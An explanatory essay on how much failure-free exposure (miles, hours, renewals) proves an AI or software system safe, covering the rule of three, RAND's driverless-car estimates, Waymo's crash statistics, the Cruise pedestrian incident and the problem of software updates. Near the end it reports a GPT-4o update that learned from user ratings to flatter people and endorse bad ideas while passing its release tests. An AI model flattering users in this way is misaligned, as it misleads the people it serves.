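This is the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen, provided they had treated more than about 30 patients. Drug companies use it too. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned to follow 1,250 patients. If none had liver trouble, that would show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000.

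The same method works when a few failures have occurred. The chance of at most one failure is e^(−rn) × (1 + rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is 4.74. For at most two failures, the bracket gains a term, (rn)²/2, and the answer is 6.30. *Statistics* (2026), a reference chapter for particle physicists, tabulates these values up to ten failures. If the invented prescription system from earlier handles 300 renewals, the limits are:

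| Serious errors in 300 renewals | Observed rate | 95% upper limit | Renewals needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.00/300 = 1.0% | 300 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 4.74/300 = 1.6% | 474 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 6.30/300 = 2.1% | 630 |

A limit of 1 per cent is not very reassuring, because at that rate a system that renews 100,000 prescriptions a year would make 1,000 serious errors. The true rate could be far lower, but 300 cases are too few to show it. The limit is higher for any subgroup. If only 40 of the 300 patients are over 80, the limit for that group is about 7.5 per cent.

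"95 per cent confidence" means that a system with a rate at or above the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record. It doesn't mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below the limit. If twenty companies each tested a system with a true error rate of 1 per cent on 300 patients, about one of them would have a clean record by luck. A company that can restart its count after every failure has the same advantage as the Colgan captain, who could always retake the test.

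### RAND's calculation for driverless cars

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they were at least as safe. Dividing 3 by the human death rate gives about 275 million miles without a single death. They also did the calculation for injuries and crashes, and for harder questions than whether the rate is below a limit:

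| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

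The bottom two rows need far more driving because they depend on counting failures. The margin of error, as a share of the failure rate, is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of failures. A 20 per cent margin therefore requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A record without failures can set an upper limit on the rate, but it can't show how far below that limit the rate is.

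A 20 per cent improvement is difficult to show because chance can hide it. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer cars about 43. But a count that averages 43 typically varies by six or seven either way, so a gap of 11 is only just large enough to be convincing. RAND calculates that a trial of 5 billion miles would detect the improvement half the time, and a trial of 11 billion miles would detect it 80 per cent of the time. Detecting a 5 per cent improvement 80 per cent of the time would take 215 billion miles.

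Even these numbers are somewhat optimistic, because they are calculated as if the human death rate were fixed and exactly known. The rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 between 1994 and 2013. It also includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile. Leaving them out would lower the human rate and lengthen the test.

RAND calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, notes that 10,000 cars could do it in about six weeks. In an online discussion among safety engineers, Derek Jones similarly called the small fleet silly, since 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day on 250 days a year, could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that RAND was asking whether to allow mass operation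 at all. A large fleet can gather the evidence quickly, but someone must first decide to allow it on the road.

Strigini is right about the order of events, but an authority could approve deployment in stages. Driving 27.5 million miles without a death, a tenth of the full distance, is enough to rule out a death rate ten times that of human drivers. The authority could start with a small fleet and enlarge it as the upper bound on the death rate falls, so that each stage limits how much harm the next could do. Kalra and Paddock suggest a similar approach, with pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as they learn more.

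### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft long before they faced it with driverless cars. Critical systems on airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not absurd, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have roughly a 10 per cent chance of one such failure. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the requirement would take three billion hours without a failure.

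In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper from the same year, Butler and Finelli considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy of a program that just met this target would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average, and one failure is hardly enough to estimate a rate.

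Testers can't reach the target quickly by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement, because the common bugs appear first and each further improvement takes longer. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experimental program whose failure rate had fallen from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent as testers removed bugs. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

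Redundancy doesn't avoid the problem either, because programmers working separately tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system acts on a majority vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together about once in several billion hours. If two instead fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably still pass without a joint failure. The same worry applies to using one AI model to check another that was trained on similar data.

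Very reliable software exists. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone exchanges that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers knew this only after many copies had been in use. For a new system, Littlewood and Strigini show that if an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, then after t hours without a failure there is an even chance that the system will run for another t hours without one. A thousand hours without a failure therefore gives an even chance of no failure in the next thousand, but very little evidence about the next million.

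One practical response is to rely less on the software. At the time, British guidelines for nuclear plants did not let designers assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater safety needed other protection as well. About 30,000 realistic tests without a failure would be enough to support that failure rate.

### How much prior evidence helps

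RAND's calculation uses no information about the car except its mileage. But developers inspect and test a car before sending it onto public roads, and a Bayesian calculation can take account of this in its prior, the initial probability that the car is safe. The calculation then updates that probability as the miles accumulate.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work this out for an assessor who is 90 per cent sure that a car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. To be cautious, the method assumes that the remaining 10 per cent is the chance of a car only just more dangerous than a human, because that is the hardest kind to tell from a safe one by a clean record. The assessor begins with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the safer car and needs 19 to 1 to be 95 per cent confident, so the record has to roughly double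 the odds. A clean record of 69 million miles is enough, because a car with the human death rate has about a 47 per cent chance of covering that distance without a death, whereas the much safer car almost certainly would.

| Prior probability that the car is 100 times safer than a human | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
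| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The 10 and 90 per cent rows are the paper's own examples, and the others follow from the same formula. A prior of 50 per cent gives almost exactly the distance RAND calculated. A prior of 90 per cent cuts that distance by three-quarters, but a sceptic with a low prior needs far more driving than RAND calculated.

The 90 per cent is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the justification could come from a simple safety system, separate from the AI, that engineers can verify by ordinary methods and that stops the car when something goes wrong. It could also come from simulation, or from how similar systems turned out. Passing a good competency test is also a reason to start with a higher prior, so such tests could reduce the exposure a licence requires.

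A developer's past successes justify only limited confidence in its next system. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has met its target n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90 per cent therefore takes eight successes. If the target is a self-driving car 100 times safer than a human driver, then by the rule of three, demonstrating just one of those successes would take more than 27 billion miles without a fatality.

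The prior also no longer helps if a death occurs. After one death, the formula requires about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million, while the simple method requires 435 million. The assessor's confidence rested on the car being extraordinarily safe, and a single death is strong evidence against that. The size of the increase depends partly on how close to perfect the assessor thought the car might be. A company that wins early permission by claiming near-perfection should therefore expect to lose much of the benefit of that claim at the first fatal crash.

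Littlewood and Strigini had reached a similar conclusion about software in general. To believe after 1,000 hours without a failure that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours, someone must have believed nearly the same thing before the test began.

### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that past exposure resembles future use, that failures are independent, that someone notices them, and that the system stays the same. Strigini concedes that such assumptions are normally wrong. He still finds the calculations useful, because if the evidence can't support a claim even under these assumptions, the claim is certainly too optimistic in practice.

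A car that has driven 275 million miles in dry, sunny suburbs has shown very little about how it handles snow. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a failure in one city, enough for 95 per cent confidence there, and that the company wants to move to another. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the new city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs another 19 million failure-free miles. If she is only 80 per cent sure, it needs about 170 million. This is more than the original test required because she had strong independent reasons to trust the car in the first city, and for the second she has only a comparison.

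Cases are not independent when they largely repeat one another. If the 300 prescription renewals came from 30 patients who each renewed the same drug ten times, and the software treats an unchanged file the same way each time, there are only about 30 independent cases, and the limit is about 10 per cent rather than 1. Failures can also come in clusters. A power cut that puts out the traffic lights could cause every car in a fleet to fail within minutes, and driving on days without a power cut provides no evidence about that risk. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for such dependence by giving the system a separate, unknown probability of failing again straight after a failure.

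A wrong dose is easier to miss than a fatal crash, because the patient might faint three weeks later and go to a different doctor, who blames the heat. If the company hears about only half of the serious errors, the true limit after a clean record is 6/n instead of 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm before drawing conclusions from its absence. Poor reporting can also bias the comparison against the machine. Kalra and Paddock estimate that the true human crash rate may be 382 per 100 million miles, twice the reported figure, so a self-driving car that records every scrape would look unfairly bad compared with police statistics.

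The last assumption fails as soon as the company improves its product. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a claim about a system's reliability only if they used the same version of the software as the claim covers. If, after 200 renewals, the prescription company corrects a fault in how its system reads doses, only the last 100 renewals strictly count, and the limit rises to 3 per cent. The earlier renewals are excluded because a repair can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

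### Ways to shorten the test

Counting less serious failures is the easiest way to reduce the number of miles needed. Shortly after RAND published its study, Bishop (2016), a safety consultant, posted an online comment titled *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, in which he proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. By his reading of RAND's graph, about a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could drive in a year. He argued that seat belts and airbags would still prevent crashes from becoming fatal, whoever was driving. Thomas (2016), replying under the same title, added that the cars would have to drive in the same range of conditions as humans and encounter each condition as often.

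Bishop's method also assumes that crashes predict deaths equally well for human drivers and driverless cars. Americans have roughly 174 reported crashes for each death. A driverless car might have half as many crashes per mile, mostly by avoiding bumps in car parks, but still fail to detect pedestrians at night. If one in 60 of its crashes were fatal, it would cause about 1.6 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. Crash counts are good evidence about minor harm, but estimating deaths from them also requires studying which kinds of crash the car has.

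Targeted scenarios go further by creating the dangerous situation on purpose. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van about once in a million miles. A tester who stages 300 varied versions of this with a dummy, and sees no collision, can put an upper limit of 1 per cent on the chance of a collision in each encounter, or at most about one such collision per 100 million miles. Ordinary driving would take about 300 million miles to produce as many encounters.

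This saves an enormous amount of testing, but the tester has to think of the situation, know how often it arises and stage it realistically. The result also covers only that danger. If twenty dangers each have a limit of one collision per 100 million miles, the combined limit is twenty collisions per 100 million miles. Testers also can't assume that software that passes harder scenarios will pass easier ones. A bridge that holds 20 tonnes will hold ten, but Littlewood and Strigini explain that software has no such continuity, since an unusual combination of ordinary inputs can make it fail.

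Simulation can speed up testing if the system would otherwise spend time waiting between inputs. In Butler and Finelli's example, a flight-control program receives about ten inputs a second. At a tenth of a second per test, checking it takes as long as flying, which means more than a million years for their target. A system that received only one input a day could be tested on the same number of days' work in about 1.3 years. Renewing prescriptions is closer to the slow case, since a patient may come back only every few months while software can process a file in seconds.

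Someone still has to decide whether each answer was right. A doctor who spent one minute on each of a million simulated renewals would need about nine working years. A program could do it instead, but then its mistakes matter as much as the system's. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, and that the doubt is now whether the simulator and the judging program can be trusted.

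Three million simulated renewals without an error would give a limit of one in a million, but only for simulated patients. If one real patient in 10,000 is harmed because a pharmacy's computer sends doses in the wrong unit, and nobody has put that fault into the simulator, the true rate is at least a hundred times the limit. Another three million simulated renewals would not reveal the fault. Zhao and colleagues use simulation only to strengthen the assessor's prior, so that it reduces the real-world operation needed without replacing it.

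## What the mileage of driverless cars shows

RAND calculated in 2016 that a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, the driverless-taxi company Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver aboard and was adding more than 4 million a week.

As Strigini expected, almost all of those miles came after Waymo had permission to operate. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), gives the early totals. In 2020, the year Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix, its cars drove only 74,000 miles there without a driver. Even if those miles caused no injuries, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 40 injury crashes per million miles, about 20 times the human rate in Phoenix. The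 first-year totals were 70,000 miles in San Francisco (2022) and 140,000 in Los Angeles (2023). Waymo reached its first million driverless miles in January 2023, according to its *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023). Driverless mileage therefore can't have been much of a reason for letting the cars start, and the company and the authorities had to rely on supervised driving and tests.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

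The latest figures, which Waymo published in September 2026, cover Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They count every crash of a given severity in which something touched a Waymo car, whoever was at fault. The company publishes the rates and the reductions, and the approximate numbers of crashes in the last two columns follow from them:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers |
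|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 | 58 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 | 437 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 183 | 1,024 |

The gap is too large for luck to explain, even with only three serious crashes. The method that gave 95 per cent upper limits of 4.74 for one failure and 6.30 for two gives 7.75 for three. Waymo's true rate of serious crashes is therefore unlikely to be above about 13 per cent of the human rate, if the estimate of the human rate is right.

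The reductions in crashes have barely changed as the fleet has grown. Waymo (2026) reported 94 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 220 million miles. Some of that stability is automatic, because each data release includes all the earlier miles. But subtracting the previous release from the latest gives roughly 28 injury crashes in the newest three months, compared with about 160 for human drivers, so the recent reduction in injury crashes looks much like the earlier one.

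The total number of crashes can rise while the rate per mile falls. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled as the company expanded, but the rate per mile went down.

Waymo's advantage is largest at junctions, where its cars had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. It is smallest in rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. Those 88 make up nearly half of all the injury crashes Waymo's cars had.

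### Building the human benchmark

A reduction of 82 per cent depends on the human crash rate used for comparison, and there are several ways to get that rate badly wrong. The simplest is to compare crashes with crashed vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle for every 100. A company counts its own crashed vehicles, so the human rate has to count vehicles too. In 2022 Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so an analyst who used the first number would make a driverless fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

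Waymo calculates its benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger cars and excluding freeways. It then makes two adjustments.

The first correction is for unreported crashes. Federal researchers estimate that people don't report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to include them. Without this correction, the rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo doesn't make this correction for serious injuries or airbags, which probably biases those two comparisons slightly against its own cars.

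The second adjustment is for location, and it can matter much more. Imagine a city where people have six injury crashes per million miles in the centre and two in the suburbs. If they do a fifth of their driving in the centre, the city's average is 2.8. A taxi company that does 70 per cent of its driving in the centre would have 4.8 if its cars crashed as often as people do in each area. If its cars have two, their crash rate is 29 per cent below the city average but 58 per cent below that of people driving in the same places. To adjust for this, Waymo divides each city into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the miles its own cars drive there.

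Waymo's result in San Francisco varies widely with the benchmark used. Waymo's adjusted benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues got 1.27 by using the whole urban area, including Oakland, without weighting by location. Correcting for unreported crashes raises that to about 1.9, and most of the remaining difference presumably comes from geography. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90 per cent below the adjusted benchmark but would be only about 64 per cent below 1.9. The weighted benchmark is fairer, since Waymo's cars spend much of their time in dense traffic, but the exact percentage depends heavily on a model of where accidents happen.

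Waymo can't adjust its comparison with human drivers for time of day, because official mileage figures are yearly averages that don't separate night from day. Teoh and colleagues found that 41 per cent of the Waymo crashes in their study happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of the human ones. If Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night than people do, when crash rates are higher, the human benchmark is too low and Waymo's advantage is somewhat larger than it appears.

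### Why there is no result for deaths alone

Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a separate comparison of fatal crashes to be statistically significant, so it doesn't publish one. RAND's estimate that 275 million miles would be enough applied only to a record without any deaths.

In the cities and years of the IIHS study, human drivers were in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million. This is about twice RAND's rate, partly because the study counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and leaves out freeways, which are safer per mile. Roughly, then, average drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. If a driverless fleet had none over that distance, the upper confidence limit would be three, which would rule out the human rate. With one fatal crash the limit would be 4.74, still below six. With two it would be 6.30, and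 the data would no longer show that the fleet was better, even if a speeding driver had run into a stationary taxi in both cases.

Waymo says it will publish a result once it has driven enough miles to detect a difference, according to a calculation made in advance. This is good practice, because a company free to choose when to publish would wait until chance made its results look good. Until then, the combined figure for serious injuries and deaths is the best available. It is also fairly strong evidence about deaths alone, unless the rare serious crashes of driverless cars are unusually lethal.

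### Analyses by outsiders

IIHS has the best claim to independence. Its researchers took 977 incidents that companies had reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, and removed those that happened off public roads, weren't crashes, or occurred while a person was driving. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. The companies had to report almost every scrape, so this test was meant to make their crashes comparable with those of ordinary drivers. The researchers considered the impact, the damage, any injuries and the possible reasons for any tow. They didn't treat a tow alone as proof of a serious crash, because a light knock to an expensive sensor can leave a driverless car unable to move.

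The researchers judged that 22 per cent of the incidents were at least possibly worth reporting. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. Waymo's crash rate was therefore 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers, and 81 per cent lower for crashes with injuries. The injury figure is almost identical to Waymo's own 82 per cent, although the researchers built their benchmark differently.

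Their results varied by city, from 76 per cent lower in Phoenix to 3 per cent higher in Austin, with San Francisco 35 per cent lower. The Austin figure came from two crashes in about half a million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

The IIHS analysis is less independent than it looks, because it uses mileage that Waymo supplied and crash accounts that the companies wrote. The wording of those accounts can influence readers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify crashes from the companies' descriptions, and compared the results with separate data on which parts of the vehicles had touched. In 26 crashes the contact data indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but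 those in the IIHS analysis relied on the same kind of text.

Jang's study compares the kinds of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have, so it doesn't depend on mileage. In the more serious rear-end collisions, human drivers strike another vehicle as often as they are struck, while driverless cars did so only about an eighth as often as they were struck. This fits the IIHS finding that Waymo cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often per mile than people did. Other drivers also ran into Waymo cars 40 per cent less often than into human-driven ones, though with so few crashes that the difference could be chance. If the difference is real, it counts against one possible explanation of Jang's result, that driverless cars are hit because they brake abruptly.

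Insurance claims are another source of evidence, and they reflect who was legally responsible. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with those for human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the result as 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injury. The reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent against people driving recent models with modern safety features, so newer cars explain little of Waymo's advantage.

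### What the comparisons leave out

Critics say that Waymo's cars drive only on city streets the company has mapped in advance, that severe crashes are few, and that most of the research comes from the company or its partners, Quartz reports. The IIHS study partly addresses the third objection, and the serious-injury figures now address the second reasonably well. The first is harder to dismiss, but it limits the conclusion more than it undermines it. Both sides of the comparison exclude freeways, where 22 per cent of the human crashes in the IIHS cities took place, and none of Waymo's five areas gets much snow, so the record is good evidence only about taxis on city streets in mild weather.

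Injury rates are also hard to compare because driverless cars are often empty, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. Jang found that 28 per cent of driverless cars' more serious crashes injured someone, against 66 per cent of human drivers'. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about two-fifths of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers.

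Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that its cars also have 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag goes off. This is a good answer because it shows that the cars have fewer hard collisions. The public also benefits when a car has no occupants to injure, unless the empty driving adds much more traffic to the road.

A more fundamental objection is that the human benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues write that having fewer crashes than people does not in itself make a driverless car safe, and that it is just as legitimate to compare the car with how well a person could drive. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate from police records. The average for all drivers is the right comparison for deciding whether robotaxis reduce injuries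 in a city, since those are the drivers they replace. But a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a careful friend would want a comparison with sober, attentive drivers.

### Miles with a human driver ready to take over

Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles, while Tesla's customers have driven billions using a system the company calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The system steers, brakes and changes lanes while a person watches, ready to intervene. Tesla says cars using it go several times as far between major collisions as the average American driver. In January 2026 Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote that safe driving without supervision would take roughly 10 billion miles of training data.

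Musk treats exposure as practice. The miles may well help, because Tesla can record difficult moments and retrain the software on them. The benefit depends on which recordings the company uses and how, so total mileage doesn't show that the training worked.

The crash rate over supervised miles measures the software and the driver together. Suppose one system would crash once in 100,000 miles if left alone, but its drivers prevent 99 of every 100 of those crashes. Another would crash once in 10 million miles, and its drivers prevent none. Both would crash once per 10 million supervised miles, although without a driver the first would crash a hundred times as often as the second. Ten billion more supervised miles would measure the combined rate very precisely but still not distinguish the two systems.

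Having a person supervise an automated car can also be less safe than it sounds. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that people's attention fades because watching a machine is monotonous, and that many trust the system too much. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel.

Assessing the software alone would require recording every time the driver took over and then working out, probably by simulation, what would have happened otherwise. Supervised test miles by trained employees are more useful for this than customers' miles because a company can require its staff to log each intervention. The result still depends on the simulation, and a nervous test driver will take over in many situations that the car would have handled.

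Crash totals alone can't show that Tesla's driver-assistance systems are riskier than other companies'. Most federal crash reports about such systems concern Tesla cars, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this to the size of Tesla's fleet rather than to a higher risk per mile. IIHS notes that Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, and that no federal rule requires the others to. Outsiders can therefore count the crashes of other companies' driverless cars but can't calculate their crash rates per mile.

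### Cruise and the pedestrian in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had driven millions of miles without a human aboard by the autumn of 2023, mostly in San Francisco. On 2 October a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and moved the car out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet.

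California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and Cruise took its cars off the road. NHTSA afterwards reached a consent order with Cruise because the company had not fully reported the crash.

Millions of miles had provided almost no evidence about what a driverless Cruise car would do after hitting a person. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes involving these cars over the whole life of the service, and only two involved a pedestrian, so the relevant sample was at most two. A low crash rate makes this problem worse because it leaves fewer collisions to study.

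A competency test could have produced dozens of examples in a week. Testers would hit dummies at low speed from different angles, leave some in front of the car and some partly underneath, and check that the car stayed where it was. They could have designed this test without imagining the exact accident, by deciding that a driver must know what to do after a collision, which the law already expects of people. But a test that covered only avoiding collisions, as a driving test might, would have missed the fault, because the first impact was very hard to avoid.

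It is difficult to say whether Cruise was worse than Waymo overall. The IIHS researchers thought the Cruise car was, or may have been, mainly responsible in nine of its reportable driverless crashes (22 per cent), compared with ten (16 per cent) for Waymo. These crashes happened in different places and years, and without Cruise's mileage we can't compare the two companies' crash rates.

Neither a driving test nor accumulated mileage would have revealed the company's failure to report the crash fully. An authority that relies on a record of exposure also needs the operator to keep it honestly.

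### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. In September 2025, someone in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car stopping beside such a bus and then driving around its front. NHTSA opened an investigation. Cameras on Austin school buses recorded about twenty similar violations that autumn. Waymo changed its software and in December recalled more than 3,000 cars, which in practice meant telling the regulator about the update. Austin's school district kept reporting violations after the change.

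None of this appears in Waymo's safety statistics, because the cars didn't hit anyone. A risk that a system takes regularly doesn't show up in a crash record until it causes a crash. Even if a car had seriously injured a child, that would have added one crash to a total more than fifty below the human benchmark.

This would be easy to test. If a car wrongly passes a stopped bus one time in ten, 30 staged encounters have a 96 per cent chance of revealing the fault. A school bus is also an obvious item for the list, since every state's driving manual covers it. The encounters would need to vary, however. Waymo said the car in Atlanta had come out of a driveway that the bus partly blocked, at an angle from which the lights and the sign weren't visible. A test in which every car approached the bus from behind on a straight road might have missed the fault. Testers would also have to repeat the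 whole set after the software update, because the first repair evidently didn't work everywhere.

American school-transport officials estimate that human drivers, too, pass stopped school buses tens of millions of times a year. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting a terrible human record. He has a point, and withdrawing Waymo's cars over the buses would probably have led to more injuries overall. But every Waymo car ran much the same software, so a fault that a tester could have found in an afternoon was present in several cities at once, whereas one person's bad habit affects only one car. An authority could let the fleet keep operating because of its aggregate record and still require it to pass the school-bus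 test.

### Tests before release

Waymo says it decides whether a new version is ready using a set of tests with acceptance criteria and a safety case. It doesn't use its crash statistics for that decision, but says it uses the mileage afterwards to check whether the process worked.

One of these tests compares the car with a simulated driver who is sober and always watching the danger. Waymo calls this model NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Researchers measure how quickly attentive people react when, say, another car starts to turn across their path, and program the simulated driver to brake or swerve after that delay. They then put the simulated driver and Waymo's software into the same conflict and compare the results. This is a stricter comparison than police records allow, because the simulated driver is never drunk or distracted.

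In the other main test, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the vehicles with a simulated Waymo car. The simulated car avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

The perfect score is limited evidence of skill, because many people who start fatal crashes are speeding, drunk or running a red light, and software can avoid those crashes just by obeying the speed limit and stopping at red lights. The 82 per cent is more informative, because in those crashes the car has to deal with someone else's mistake. In a smaller comparison that Waymo published in 2022, also using reconstructed fatal crashes, its software prevented 12 of 16 collisions (75 per cent) and the attentive-driver model prevented 10 (62.5 per cent), a difference of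 only two crashes.

In these tests, the software did well in simulated conflicts at junctions and conflicts caused by other people's errors, and the cars later had very few injury crashes of these kinds on the road. This is some evidence that a good set of competency tests can predict performance, though it comes from one company that designed both the tests and the car. A regulator in 2020 would have had to take the tests largely on trust.

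Tests built from fatal human crashes also miss situations that people handle without thinking but in which a machine can fail. Hardly any human driver who had just felt someone go under the car would then pull over to the kerb, so a tester working from records of ordinary fatal crashes would have had no reason to check whether a driverless car would do so.

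## Whether a record still counts after the system changes

Waymo has recorded 271 million driverless miles, but it has released many versions of its software and hardware since 2020, and the current version has probably driven only a small share of the total. A pilot's logbook records the flights of one person whose skills change gradually, so last year's flights are still good evidence of how she flies now. When she moves to a new type of airliner, she keeps her total hours but has to earn a new rating for that type. An AI system can keep its name after its developer has replaced everything that determines how it behaves, and an authority then has to decide how much of the old record still counts.

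### What can change behind the same name

Some systems do not change while in use. If the company behind the invented prescription system leaves its software alone for a year, the software does not improve from handling that year's renewals. But all of those renewals count as a sample of its performance, because the same version is still in use.

An authority can't keep a record valid just by forbidding changes to the system, because drug warnings, roads and laws change too. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt* instead requires makers of driverless cars to certify that they will update the software as needed for safety, adapt it to new traffic laws by the day these take effect, and keep its maps current.

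Retraining a model on data from its use is the closest software comes to learning on the job, but it can make the model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, using an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. According to the company, the model had done well in its standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured flattery. OpenAI had an enormous amount of experience to draw on, and from it the model learnt, in part, to please people at the expense of helping them.

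A developer may also release an entirely new model under an old product name. The new model may well be better, since methods improve. But Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, point out that a replacement can still be worse if it is an unusually poor result of a better process, or if the old system was an unusually good result of a worse one.

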